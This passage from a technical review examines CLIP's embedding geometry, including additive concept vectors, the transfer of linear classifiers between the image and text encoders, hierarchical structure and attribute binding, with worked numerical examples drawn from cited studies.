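An example in two dimensions shows why the steps must be perpendicular. Suppose a red car is at (0, 0), a red bike at (1, 0), a blue car at (0.4, 1) and a blue bike at (1.4, 1). These points are additive, but the steps for colour and object are not perpendicular. On data that a straight line can separate, gradient descent approaches the boundary with the widest margin. If we train a colour readout on the two red objects and the blue car, that boundary is the horizontal line at height 0.5. If we train it on the red car and the two blue objects, the boundary is the sloping line 0.4a + b = 0.58, where a and b are the two coordinates. Both readouts classify all four points correctly, as does every other colour or object readout trained on three of the points. But the first classifies an image at (0, 0.55) as blue, and the second classifies it as red.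 If we move the blue car to (0, 1) and the blue bike to (1, 1), the steps become perpendicular, and training on any three of the points gives the same colour boundary and the same object boundary.

In this example, transferability holds without perpendicular steps, and only stability fails. The "requires" in the paper's title therefore depends heavily on stability, which Uselis and colleagues call an idealisation. Their theory also keeps the image encoder fixed and retrains readouts on different data, whereas CLIP learns its encoder once and takes its readouts from captions without retraining them. A model could recombine concepts well in practice without exactly this geometry.

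To separate every combination of k concepts, the embedding space needs at least k dimensions, however many values each concept has. In a plane, for example, three straight lines create at most seven regions, one too few for the eight combinations of three two-valued concepts. ViT-L/14 has 768 dimensions, far more than this minimum for any short list of concepts.

### How closely released models comply

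Uselis and colleagues measured additivity in CLIP, SigLIP and DINO (a family of image models trained without captions). They used three sets of artificial or controlled images: PUG-Animal (rendered animals), dSprites (simple shapes) and MPI3D (objects on a robotic arm). They knew the value of every concept in every image, and computed the concept vectors by averaging, as for ideal words.

They then calculated R², the share of variance that the additive fit explains, after two adjustments. They kept only the directions that trained probes use, which removes variation unrelated to the listed concepts, and they rescaled the embeddings so that a few high-variance directions would not dominate. A perfect additive fit would score 1. Depending on the dataset, the trained models scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and a randomly initialised model scored between 0.12 and 0.42. The trained models scored higher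 than the random one on every dataset, but much of their variance is not additive, even in these selected directions.

The steps for different concepts were close to perpendicular. Their average cosine was between 0.09 and 0.12, or an angle of about 83 to 85 degrees, compared with 0.32 in the untrained model. Within a single concept, the average was between 0.53 and 0.55. For embeddings of length 1, however, perpendicular steps are not separate evidence for the theory. If four such embeddings are exactly additive, the squared lengths give

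‖y(red, bike)‖² − ‖y(blue, bike)‖² − ‖y(red, house)‖² + ‖y(blue, house)‖² = 2 (u_red − u_blue) · (u_bike − u_house)

The left side is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, so the colour step and the object step must be perpendicular. For the same reason, any parallelogram whose corners lie on a sphere is a rectangle. CLIP normalises its embeddings, so we should expect near-perpendicular steps wherever additivity nearly holds, whether or not the readouts are stable.

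The team trained probes on 10 per cent of the concept combinations and tested them on held-out combinations. Models with more additive embeddings, as measured by R², had higher accuracy on the held-out combinations. The pattern also appeared when captions supplied the readouts, on PUG-Animal and on ImageNet-AO, a set of images with attribute-object labels. The models differ in many other ways, so additivity may be a by-product of good training rather than the cause of the higher accuracy. The DINO results show that an image encoder can develop partly additive embeddings without training on captions.

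### Specific concepts and general ones

Colours and objects vary independently, but many concepts are nested, such as labrador within dog and dog within animal. In *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026) define hierarchical angular separation to mean that every general concept is closer in angle to each of its own subtypes than to any concept on another branch. For example, "dog" should have a higher cosine with "labrador" and "corgi" than with "cat" or "lorry". The definition excludes comparisons with the concept's own ancestors, such as "animal".

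To measure violations, the researchers ranked each general concept's subtypes by their angle from it and recorded the similarity of the subtype at the 95th percentile, so that a single outlier would have little influence. The violation rate is the percentage of concepts on other branches that are at least that similar to the general concept. They took the tree from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by kind, and represented each concept by the average of its ImageNet photographs. As a baseline, they shuffled the groups of photographs among the ends of the branches.

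| Representation of the images | Violations, per cent | With a shuffled tree |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 26.5 | 51.0 |
| Untrained ViT-L/14 | 27.9 | 56.8 |
| OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 | 2.95 | 32.9 |
| Random vectors | 76.0 | 76.3 |

Even raw pixels have about half as many violations as their shuffled baseline. Photographs of related things probably resemble one another in simple ways. For example, fish often appear against water. An untrained encoder preserves this resemblance, and training greatly strengthens it. The shuffled baselines differ because each general concept is an average of its subtypes, so it resembles them somewhat even when the grouping is arbitrary.

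An earlier version of the measurement would have been misleading because the averages for concepts such as "dog" and "labrador" could include the same photographs, which is enough to make them similar. With shared photographs, random vectors had a violation rate of 1.19 per cent, lower than CLIP's 2.76 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues therefore split the photographs of each category into halves and compared a general concept from one half with other concepts from the other half. The rate for random vectors rose to 76 per cent, while CLIP's stayed at 2.76 per cent.

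For captions, by contrast, an untrained text encoder produces many violations, and only training lowers the rate. The researchers found the same difference between the image and text encoders in several sizes of CLIP and in SigLIP 2. In *LiteEmbed*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2026) observed a related pattern among CLIP's captions. The direction of greatest variance separated cats from cars, while the fourth direction mainly separated breeds. They plotted only a few categories and did not measure how general the pattern is.

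### How captions acquire the arrangement of images

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the contrast to how people write captions. A photograph of a labrador may be captioned "a labrador", "a dog" or "an animal". The caption "a dog" therefore accompanies photographs of labradors, corgis and other breeds. The contrastive loss pulls the caption's embedding towards the embeddings of all these photographs, so it ends up near the direction of their average.

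To derive this, the researchers hold the image embeddings fixed and treat each caption embedding as a vector that can move freely, with a penalty on its squared length. Suppose that N images have M different captions, and Nₖ of the images have caption k. When the penalty is strong, the caption vectors stay short and the softmax gives nearly equal probabilities to all the options. Each caption is then pulled towards its own images and pushed away from all images about equally. To a first approximation, the best caption vector points along

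x̄ₖ − ξₖ x̄, where ξₖ = ½ (1 + N / (M Nₖ))

Here x̄ₖ is the mean of the images with caption k, and x̄ is the mean of all images. For a caption of average frequency, Nₖ is N/M and ξₖ is 1, so the caption points from x̄ towards x̄ₖ. For a caption half as common, ξₖ is 1.5. A simpler, linear version of the contrastive loss gives an exact solution of the same form.

The theorem bounds the violation rate of each caption by the rate for the corresponding image averages, once near-violations are also counted. It assumes, among other things, that captions cover all their subtypes equally and that image averages are large compared with the noise and with the term ξₖx̄. All concepts that no caption mentions receive the same text vector, so the arrangement cannot transfer to them from the images.

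CLIP's training differs from this setting in three important ways. CLIP trains both encoders together, while the proof fixes the image vectors. CLIP also scales its text vectors to length 1, while the proof penalises their length without fixing it. For the usual contrastive loss, the proof requires a penalty strong enough to make the softmax nearly uniform, but CLIP's low temperature makes it more peaked.

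Experiments suggest that the mechanism works under broader conditions than the proof covers. In a simulated hierarchy with the usual contrastive loss, violations among captions fell to zero at a penalty of 0.001, well before the caption vectors closely matched the image averages. At a penalty of 0.00001, the violation rate was only 1.76 per cent. With the general captions shuffled among the images, the rate was around 60 per cent at every penalty tested.

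They also calculated the best text vectors for real CLIP image averages under the linear loss. The theorem gives no guarantee here because the averages do not meet its size condition. The calculated captions had a violation rate of 9.58 per cent, compared with 2.95 per cent for the images and 54 per cent for captions calculated after shuffling. Most of the arrangement therefore survives in the calculated captions, and this depends on which captions accompany which images. The theorem's bound is too loose because it allows each vector to shift in the worst possible direction, whereas subtracting the mean shifts them all along one line.

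The formula also connects nested concepts with additive ones. It subtracts the average of everything from the average of a group, which is how Trager and colleagues compute an ideal word. If "a bike" accompanies photographs of bikes in many colours, the colours average out, and the caption should point along the image encoder's ideal word for bikes. The caption "a banana" would also point partly towards yellow, because most photographs of bananas show that colour. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether the mechanism extends beyond hierarchies to other kinds of compositional structure.

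## Whether a linear classifier trained on one encoder works on the other

A linear classifier trained to recognise dogs from CLIP's image embeddings can also be applied to caption embeddings, because both have the same number of coordinates. It often classifies the captions correctly.

A linear classifier trained on photographs can transfer to captions in three senses. In the weakest, it ranks captions correctly, so captions about dogs get higher dog scores than other captions, but the cut-off learned from photographs may be in the wrong place. In a stronger sense, the cut-off is right too, so photographs and captions share a decision boundary. In the third, a separate classifier trained on captions would learn the same weight vector. Counting errors can test the first two, but low error rates don't establish the third.

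### What a constant gap does to the scores

Let the classifier give class k the score w_k·x + b_k, and suppose that each caption's embedding equals its image's embedding minus a constant gap vector g. (In CLIP the offset is only roughly constant.) The caption's score is then

w_k·(x − g) + b_k = (w_k·x + b_k) − w_k·g

The extra term, −w_k·g, is the same for every input, so it acts as a change to the bias of class k. Each class score therefore ranks the captions in the same order as their images. But the difference between the scores for classes j and k shifts by (w_j − w_k)·g, so the decisions are guaranteed to stay the same only if g is perpendicular to w_j − w_k for every pair of classes. A classifier that decides separately whether each object is present must meet the stricter condition that every w_k·g is zero.

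For example, let the gap be (0, 0.8). The dog class has weights (1, 1) and a bias of −0.4, and the cat class has weights (−1, 0) and no bias.

| Input | Embedding | Dog score | Cat score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Photograph of a cat | (−0.3, 0.4) | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Caption "a dog" | (0.3, −0.4) | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Caption "a cat" | (−0.3, −0.4) | −1.1 | 0.3 |

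Each caption's dog score is 0.8 lower than its photograph's, so the classifier labels both captions as cats. It still ranks them correctly, with a higher dog score for "a dog" than for "a cat". A classifier whose dog class had weights (1, 0) and no bias would give the photographs exactly the same scores and label both captions correctly. We can't use the photographs to determine which classifier is better, because they all have the same second coordinate.

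Whether a classifier transfers therefore depends on the weight that training gives to the gap direction, which the training data do not determine. Zhang and colleagues prove that this weight is zero in an idealised case. They assume that the gap is the same for every pair, that all images have the same coordinate along it, and that the images average to zero in the other directions. Their classifier has no bias term and minimises squared error plus a penalty on large weights. A nonzero weight along the gap would add the same constant to a class's score for every image. This would increase the error, because the targets and the rest of the score both average to zero.

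The weight along the gap is more useful in real classifiers. CLIP's image embeddings don't average to zero in the other directions, so a classifier without a bias term can use the gap coordinate in place of one. Even if a classifier has a bias term, gradient descent adjusts it and the weight along the gap together, because both add a constant to the images' scores.

The average cosines for COCO put the mean photograph at about 0.39 along the gap direction and the mean caption at −0.44. Suppose the classifier for a rare object has a weight of −5 along the gap. This weight lowers the score for photographs and raises it for captions, so the score shifts by about 4.1 between the two. An object with a probability of 2 per cent for a photograph would get 55 per cent for its caption.

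### Transfer in both directions

Zhang and colleagues tested transfer between the image and text encoders of CLIP ViT-B/32 in 2023. On COCO, they trained classifiers on 118,000 photographs, or on one caption for each, to predict which of 80 kinds of object were present. They measured performance by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each kind of object and averages the results. On ImageNet, they trained on 40,000 photographs, or on 64,000 captions made by putting the 1,000 category names into 80 templates, and measured accuracy. They repeated the tests after subtracting each modality's mean from its embeddings.

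| Training data | COCO: photographs | COCO: captions | ImageNet: photographs | ImageNet: captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 67.9 | 54.3 | 70.9 | 85.2 |
| Photographs, centred | 67.8 | 61.7 | 70.5 | 87.5 |
| Captions | 48.3 | 66.3 | 49.5 | 99.7 |
| Captions, centred | 47.7 | 66.3 | 50.5 | 99.8 |

A random classifier scores about 4 on COCO, so transfer works in both directions. The paper also reports that the image-trained classifier made the same yes-or-no decision for a photograph and its caption 96.4 per cent of the time. This figure is high partly because most kinds of object are absent from most photographs. A classifier that always answered no would score 100 per cent, and the random classifier scored 86.4.

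Captions don't mention everything in a photograph, so the image-trained classifier's score on COCO captions should be compared with the 66.3 that a caption-trained classifier achieves. The image-trained classifier scores 12.0 points lower than that without centring and 4.6 points lower with it. Most of the gap therefore came from misplaced decision boundaries, as the derivation predicts.

In the other direction, from text to images, centring did not raise macro F1, although the classifier's cross-entropy loss on photographs fell from 0.157 to 0.066, close to the image-trained classifier's 0.050. A low loss with a low F1 suggests that the probabilities were reasonable but too rarely crossed the threshold for "present". Centring shifts the embeddings without changing their spread, so scores on the other modality can still be too small. Centring made less difference on ImageNet, perhaps because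 the categories are about equally common and the classifier has less need for a different offset for each one.

The image-trained ImageNet classifier scored 85.2 on captions and 70.9 on photographs. The captions are an easier test because every one contains the category's name. On captions, the image-trained classifier scored 14.5 points lower than the caption-trained one, and on photographs the caption-trained classifier scored 21.3 points lower than the image-trained one.

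Zhang and colleagues attribute the poorer transfer from captions to their lack of variety. The captions for one category differ only in their template, so they form a tight cluster, and many different boundaries separate these clusters almost perfectly. The captions don't show which of those boundaries would also work for photographs of, say, dogs in different poses, lighting and surroundings. Training on these captions worked less well than using caption embeddings directly as weights, which gave the same model 63.3 per cent in tests by Yi and colleagues.

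The better-performing direction can be used to find an image classifier's weak spots by testing it on captions. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on Waterbirds photographs, in which 95 per cent of water birds appear on water. The caption test predicted 32.6 per cent accuracy for water birds on land, and the accuracy on photographs was 32.3 per cent. The method failed for pink triangles in a set of artificial shapes, where it predicted 50.4 per cent and the true accuracy was 98.6 per cent. On Waterbirds, the rank correlation between caption and photograph results rose from 0.42 to 0.59 when the team used the probability of the correct label instead of counting right and wrong answers. This is consistent with the transfer preserving rankings better than decision boundaries.

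### Why the weights can differ when the concept direction is the same

A good classifier's weights depend on the spread of each class as well as its mean. Suppose the mean dog embedding minus the mean cat embedding is (2, 2) for both photographs and captions. Within each class, the variances along the two coordinates are 4 and 1 for photographs, and 1 and 4 for captions. If the embeddings in each class are Gaussian, the best weights are the difference in means divided by the variance, coordinate by coordinate. That gives (0.5, 2) for photographs and (2, 0.5) for captions.

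The two classifiers' weight vectors are 62 degrees apart, although the concept direction is the same in both modalities. With centred data and the threshold halfway between the classes, each classifier labels 86.8 per cent of examples correctly in its own modality and 73.2 per cent in the other. Using the concept direction as the weight vector would give 81.4 per cent accuracy on photographs.

The last case resembles zero-shot classification, because the caption vectors that Nguyen and colleagues derived also depend on the averages of the images and not on their scatter. The three methods rank in the same order in the example as on ImageNet, where the image-trained classifier scored 70.9 per cent, caption embeddings used as weights scored 63.3, and the caption-trained classifier scored 49.5. Scatter alone is enough to produce that order, though other factors may also contribute.

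Class averages transfer well for another reason. If the weight vector is the average embedding of dog photographs, its inner product with a caption is that caption's average cosine with dog photographs, and the contrastive loss acts directly on these cosines. Zhang and colleagues analyze a simplified contrastive loss with unlimited dimensions, assuming that captions are paired only with images of their own class. They prove that in this setting a classifier built from image class averages labels captions perfectly, with or without a gap between image and text embeddings.

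Caption embeddings still make worse classifier weights than averaged image embeddings. Zero-shot scores depend only on the part of an image's embedding that lies in the span of the class captions. To test whether this span omits too much, Zeng (2026), in *DEFTS*, replaced the caption vectors in CLIP ViT-L/14 with each class's average image embedding, projected into the same span. Accuracy across 12 datasets was much higher than with the captions. The span also did better than an equally large subspace chosen to preserve the most variance among images. The captions therefore identify a useful subspace, but their positions within it are not the best for classifying images. ImageNet results can't show whether the subspace is useful, because the 1,000 class captions span the entire joint space.

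*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) compares the weights of probes trained separately on images and on texts. Fitting a linear map from text embeddings to image embeddings raised the similarity between the two sets of weights to 0.75, 0.78 and 0.65 in three tests. If these are cosines, the weights were still 39 to 49 degrees apart.

A classifier can also transfer when the concept directions differ. Suppose redness moves image embeddings along (1, 0) and caption embeddings along (0.5, 0.87), which is 60 degrees away. A readout of (1, 0) learned from images still gives red captions higher scores, as long as nothing else moves captions much along the first coordinate. Successful transfer implies that the readout has a positive inner product with the other modality's concept direction, and that other differences between embeddings don't outweigh this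 effect. If the readout is exactly parallel to the image direction, the two concept directions must be less than 90 degrees apart, but the angle between them could still be large.

### Training image classifiers on text

Researchers kept training image classifiers on text after the ImageNet result, since the templates seemed to be the problem. In *TAP*, Mirza, Karlinsky and colleagues (2023) had a language model describe each class, trained a classifier to predict class names from the descriptions' CLIP embeddings, and then used it on photographs. Their prompts named the type of image, because without that context the language model described the texture "banded" as a snake and the flower "fritillary" as a butterfly. For satellite photographs, they asked what a forest or river looks like from a satellite.

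The table gives average accuracy over eight datasets with CLIP ViT-B/32.

| Text | Embeddings used as weights | Classifier trained on the text |
|---|---|---|
| Class name in one template | 52.8 | – |
| Class names only | – | 50.3 |
| Templates written for each dataset | 55.8 | 54.3 |
| Targeted descriptions | – | 58.9 |

With ordinary templates, training a classifier again did slightly worse than using the embeddings directly. The descriptions gave better results, but part of the gain may come from their wording rather than from the training. *Data Descriptions from Large Language Models with Influence Estimation* (Kim, Bae and Kim, 2025) reports that descriptions raised zero-shot accuracy on photographs of 200 bird species from 38.5 to 53.2 per cent without any classifier training.

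Mirza and colleagues also added random noise to the text embeddings during training. In the two-coordinate example, noise with a variance of 10 in each direction raises the caption variances from 1 and 4 to 11 and 14. The caption-trained weights then lie within 7 degrees of the difference between the class averages, and accuracy on photographs rises from 73.2 to 79.7 per cent. The noise keeps the classifier from relying on directions where captions vary little. With enough noise, its weights approach the difference between the average captions of the classes, which zero-shot classification uses.

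Text can also correct a classifier trained on images. When Zhang and colleagues continued training their Waterbirds classifier on captions, accuracy rose from 32.3 to 55.6 per cent for water birds on land and from 65.2 to 82.7 per cent for land birds on water. Kim and colleagues did the same with descriptions chosen for their usefulness, and accuracy rose on all nine datasets they tested, including from 71.3 to 75.1 per cent on the bird species. The gains depended on the choice of text, since descriptions from four earlier methods all lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10. Kim and colleagues also used training and validation photographs to select the descriptions, so their results don't show the effect of text alone.

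### How many photographs a class name is worth

Another way to compare text with images is to ask how many labelled photographs would be as informative as a class name. Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026), in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, treat the name as a noisy measurement of the average image of its class. Photographs scatter around that average with variance σ², and class names miss it with variance τ². Given n photographs with mean x̄ and a class name with embedding t, the best estimate of the average is

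(n x̄ + κt) / (n + κ), where κ = σ²/τ²

The name therefore counts as κ photographs. If κ is 4, the name has 80 per cent of the weight with one photograph and 20 per cent with 16. Bensaid and colleagues centre images and texts on their own means before comparing them. Using encoders that include OpenAI's CLIP, MetaCLIP and SigLIP 2, they estimate that a name counts as four to eight photographs in contrastive image-text models. In DINOv2, an image encoder to which other researchers had attached a small text component after training, a name counted as about one photograph.

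Zeng's estimates look very different. In the text subspace of CLIP, the scatter of photographs made up only about 10 per cent of the squared deviation between photographs and class names, which would make κ about one ninth. But that deviation includes any displacement shared by all the class names, which centring removes without changing any classification decision. A class name can therefore be far from its photographs and still be as useful for classification as several of them, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

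The formula assumes equal scatter in all directions, so it ignores the effect that made the two weight vectors differ in the earlier example. Bensaid and colleagues train a probe on photographs and class names together, with a penalty that pulls its weights towards the zero-shot weights. The table gives average accuracy over 11 datasets for CLIP ViT-B/16 and for PE-Core-L, a larger and newer contrastive model.

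| Model | Class names only | With 1 photograph per class | With 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 65.3 | 71.1 | 81.4 |
| PE-Core-L | 83.8 | 87.1 | 91.4 |

Adding sixteen photographs per class removes about the same share of errors in both models, 46 per cent for CLIP and 47 per cent for PE-Core-L. CLIP gains more points, 16.1 against 7.6, because it makes more errors with text weights alone. PE-Core-L's smaller gain therefore doesn't show that its text weights are much closer to ideal.

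### Linear maps from captions to classifier weights

If the best image weights differ from caption embeddings in a regular way, a linear map might convert one into the other. Heyden, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, tried this with ordinary image classifiers that had no text encoder. They took a classifier's weight vectors for known classes as the columns of a matrix W, and CLIP's text embeddings of descriptions of the same classes as the columns of Z. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, gives the map

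P = WZᵀ(ZZᵀ + λI)⁻¹

A new class can be added by multiplying the text embedding of its description by P and using the result as the class's weight vector. This requires no photographs of the class and no further training.

On AWA2, a dataset of animal photographs, they fitted the map on 40 species and tested it on ten others. Most combinations of 11 image classifiers and four CLIP text encoders correctly identified 60 to 80 per cent of the photographs of new species, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. With one of the text encoders, the generated weights were about as good as those made by averaging two photographs per class. Accuracy on the new species was lower, at 46.2 per cent, when the 40 known species were also possible answers.

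The map also reproduced the weights for known species almost perfectly, but this is weak evidence of a real correspondence, because a linear map can send 40 linearly independent text embeddings exactly onto any 40 weight vectors, even random ones. Whether the relationship is regular can only be tested on new species, and the map did well on them. That result doesn't show that a concept has the same direction in both spaces, since P can rotate and stretch the text embeddings in any way that fits the weights.

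If part of a new description's embedding is perpendicular to the embeddings of all the known descriptions, the map P sends that part to zero. Heyden and colleagues call the length of this part the semantic extrapolation residual. Across four datasets, average accuracy fell as the residual rose. Within AWA2, the blue whale had the largest residual, and its generated weights were the furthest from those of a classifier retrained on blue whale photographs. On CUB, where the new classes are 50 bird species and guessing would give 2 per cent, accuracy was only 22 to 36 per cent. Many of the small differences between bird species lie outside what the known descriptions cover.

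## Which object has which attribute: information that does not cross between encoders

"A red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere" contain the same words but describe different scenes. Telling them apart requires attribute binding, which means linking each attribute to its object. Additive embeddings help a readout recognise new combinations of colour and shape in a single object, but they fail with two. If a caption's embedding is a sum with one vector for each concept, the two captions have the embeddings

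y₀ + u_red + u_cube + u_blue + u_sphere

y₀ + u_blue + u_cube + u_red + u_sphere

These sums are equal because the order of addition doesn't matter. They remain equal when scaled to length 1, and no readout, linear or nonlinear, can distinguish two identical vectors.

Suppose instead that a caption's embedding is a sum of vectors for whole objects, such as v(red, cube). The difference between the two captions is then

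v(red, cube) + v(blue, sphere) − v(blue, cube) − v(red, sphere)

This is zero whenever v(red, cube) is a colour vector plus a shape vector. All the information about binding here therefore lies in the departures from additivity, such as the difference between the vector for a red cube and the sum of the vectors for "red" and "cube".

### Bag-of-words behaviour

A bag-of-words model scores a caption by the words it contains and ignores their order. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) reported the first large test of this behaviour in image-text models. Its benchmark, ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), measures how often a model picks a photograph's correct caption over altered ones. The attribution and relation tests offer two captions, so guessing would score 50 per cent. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally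 but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh) reports that CLIP ViT-B/32 scores 63 per cent on both. The order test sets each caption against four scrambled versions, and CLIP scores 48 per cent on COCO captions, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP with shuffled captions as extra wrong answers. The resulting model, NegCLIP, scores 71 per cent on attribution, 81 on relations and 86 on the COCO order test. The gain on the order test is the hardest to interpret, because a model could reject a scrambled caption such as "a dirt with a small road on a red moped on a helmet man" as bad English without using the photograph. SugarCrepe, a later benchmark, uses fluent wrong captions. On its swap tests, NegCLIP scores 75 per cent and CLIP 62.

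### Probes within each encoder

CLIP could fail these tests because its embeddings lack the pairing information or because its score doesn't use it. To find out which, Koishigarina and colleagues made captioned images of two-object scenes, using cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours for CLEVR and 12 kinds of animal in eight colours for PUG:SPARE. For each kind of object, they trained one linear probe on image embeddings and another on caption embeddings to predict that object's colour. The test scenes paired coloured objects that had each appeared in training, but never together.

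The table gives test accuracy in per cent for CLIP ViT-L/14.

| Test | CLEVR | PUG:SPARE |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on images | 96 | 95 |
| Probe on captions | 100 | 100 |
| CLIP's choice between the correct and swapped captions | 58 | 50 |
| The same choice after a learned linear map | 95 | 94 |

The paper compares the probes with random guessing among eight colours, which scores 12.5 per cent. A stricter baseline assumes that the embedding reveals which colours are present but not which object has which. Guessing between the colours present would then score 50 per cent on PUG:SPARE and about 56 per cent on CLEVR, where one pair in eight shares a colour. The probes clearly beat this baseline too.

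These probe results don't show that training taught CLIP to bind attributes to objects. As a control, the team trained encoders to list a scene's colours without assigning them to objects. Probes on these encoders still scored 66 per cent for images and 85 for captions on CLEVR, so some pairing information remains even when training doesn't require it. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) found the same in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, where object probes on encoders with random weights scored 60 per cent on captions and 71 on images, compared with 100 and 96 for CLIP.

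A second experiment by Koishigarina and colleagues is less conclusive than the two-object test. They filled pictures with red cubes and green spheres and added one red sphere to half of them. A linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings detected the red sphere with over 80 per cent accuracy among up to 35 objects, while an untrained network and caption-based classification stayed at chance. But an additive embedding with accurate counts could also pass this test. Adding the red sphere changes the number of red objects from equal to the number of cubes to one more than it, and a linear readout can compute that difference. The two-object test avoids this problem because both arrangements contain the same colours and shapes, one of each.

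As the number of objects in CLEVR scenes rose from two to ten, probe accuracy fell from about 90 to about 60 per cent for images but stayed above 80 per cent for captions. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a more demanding measure, how much information an embedding holds about exactly which objects are present. In the vision transformers tested, the patch vectors held nearly all of this information. The class token held less than half, and recovering most of what it did hold required multiplying coordinates together. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) reports a similar limit in DINOv3, an image model trained without captions. Linear readouts recovered the geometry of a single drawn face almost perfectly, but with two faces they explained less than about 45 per cent of the variance in each feature.

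### Why the score can miss what a probe finds

For an image x, a caption y and its swapped version y′, CLIP chooses correctly only if x·(y − y′) is positive. Suppose the first coordinate represents the words or objects in a scene, while images store the pairing in the second coordinate and captions store it in the third:

| Input | Embedding |
|---|---|
| Image of a red cube and a blue sphere | (0.9, 0.3, 0) |
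| Correct caption | (0.9, 0, 0.3) |
| Swapped caption | (0.9, 0, −0.3) |

A probe on the third coordinate separates the captions perfectly, and if the swapped image is at (0.9, −0.3, 0), a probe on the second coordinate separates the images. But the image scores 0.81 with both captions, so a probe that succeeds in one tower shows that the information is present there, not that it affects the image-text score. The difference may also be present in both towers but too small to change the score much. A probe can give a small difference a large weight, whereas the difference in score, x·(y − y′), cannot exceed the distance between the two captions.

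In this example, exchanging the captions' second and third coordinates raises the correct score to 0.90 and lowers the wrong one to 0.72. Koishigarina and colleagues learned a linear map that makes this kind of correction. They froze both towers, multiplied every caption embedding by a matrix A, and trained A with the contrastive loss, using swapped captions as extra wrong answers. This raised accuracy from near chance to about 95 per cent. Before the mapping, the cosines between the image and caption probes' weights were only 0.09 to 0.20, which also suggests that the towers store the pairing along different directions.

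A map trained on COCO captions raised CLIP ViT-B/32's score on SugarCrepe's swap tests from 62 to 74 per cent, but lowered its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 56 to 46 per cent. The map also failed on combinations of colour and shape that were absent from its training data. It scored 1.29 per cent on an earlier dataset that keeps some combinations, such as brown cubes, out of training, but 94.3 per cent after the scenes were redistributed so that every combination appeared in training. The map may therefore match the two encoders' representations of each coloured object separately, without a general rule for combining colour and shape.

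### Object vectors and unseen combinations

The 2026 study by Uselis and colleagues helps to explain this failure, although it comes from the same research group and so is not an independent replication. The team estimated a vector for each coloured object by averaging the embeddings of scenes that contain it. Sums of two such vectors, adjusted for position, explained 92 per cent of the variance among CLIP's caption embeddings and 84 per cent among its image embeddings. Sums of separate colour and shape vectors explained 84 per cent for captions and 71 per cent for images.

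Consistent with the algebra, an embedding encodes which attribute belongs to which object in the part left after subtracting the concept vectors. When the researchers subtracted these vectors, probes could no longer name the concepts, but they still identified the objects in 99 per cent of captions and 85 per cent of images. When they subtracted the object vectors, accuracy fell to 4 per cent for captions and 1 per cent for images.

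They then trained small neural networks to predict CLIP's embeddings from a list of the colours and shapes in each scene. For objects missing from the training data, probes usually found the right concepts in the predicted embeddings, but identified the right objects in at most 20 per cent of cases for CLIP's image encoder. CLIP's departures from additivity apparently follow no simple rule that carries over to new objects, so there is little reason to expect them to match between the image and text encoders.

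Other dual encoders can learn such a rule. Uselis and colleagues trained pairs of transformers from scratch on artificial scenes, with a contrastive loss and cosine scoring. When training included enough of the possible objects, the models reached near-perfect accuracy on scenes made entirely of unseen objects. With 400 possible objects, they needed to see about half. With 125,000, accuracy jumped from below chance to near perfect as coverage rose from 30 to 40 per cent. In the main experiments, both encoders read sequences of symbols, which is much easier than interpreting photographs.

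Formulas that multiply concept vectors described these models best. Multiplication avoids the symmetry of addition. If a red cube's vector includes the product of "red" and "cube", coordinate by coordinate (written ⊙), then the products for the two scenes differ by

(v_red − v_blue) ⊙ (v_cube − v_sphere)

This is nonzero in every coordinate where both the colours and the shapes differ. The same rule also gives a vector for any new combination, so two encoders that learn it can agree on objects neither has seen.

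### Does cosine scoring make binding impossible?

*Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) claims that no training could solve the problem, because unit vectors compared by cosine can't represent the basic content of images and captions together with any one of attribute binding, spatial relations or negation. The proof for binding has two steps, and neither follows from the conditions the paper sets.

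Kang and colleagues first place the embedding of a picture of two objects at the normalised sum of the single-object embeddings. They derive this position by maximising the picture's similarity to the objects present and minimising its similarity to all others. But their condition requires only that objects in the picture score higher than absent ones, and many points near the sum also satisfy it.

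The second step assumes that an attribute shifts every object's embedding by the same multiple of the attribute's text vector. Under that assumption, the two arrangements have identical embeddings by the symmetry argument. The researchers call the assumption strong and test a version with random noise, in which the two embeddings have a cosine of about 1. But their condition for binding requires only a cosine below 1. Random noise is also a poor model of the systematic differences that multiplication produces.

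A small counterexample shows that content and binding can coexist. Red, blue, cube and sphere each have their own perpendicular axis, and a fifth axis encodes the pairing. One arrangement is at (1, 1, 1, 1, 0.5) and the other at (1, 1, 1, 1, −0.5), both scaled to length 1, with the same vectors used for images and captions. Each image then has a cosine of 1 with its own caption and 0.88 with the swapped one. Both images have a cosine of 0.49 with "a cube" and 0 with any object on an additional perpendicular axis. Lo (2026) proves more generally in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* that embeddings can meet a formal version of both requirements, in as few as 2k dimensions for scenes with k objects.

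The argument about negation has a similar gap. Kang and colleagues conclude that "not a cat" must point exactly opposite to "a cat". That would make "not a cat" and "not a dog" no more similar than "a cat" and "a dog", but their conditions require the negated phrases to be more similar. For two animals, all the negation conditions can be met without exact opposites. For example, "a cat" could be at (1, 0, 0), "a dog" at (0, 1, 0), "not a cat" at (−0.71, 0, 0.71) and "not a dog" at (0, −0.71, 0.71), with each animal's image at the same point as its name. Each phrase is then least similar to its own negation, and the two negated phrases have a cosine of 0.5, compared with 0 for "a cat" and "a dog".

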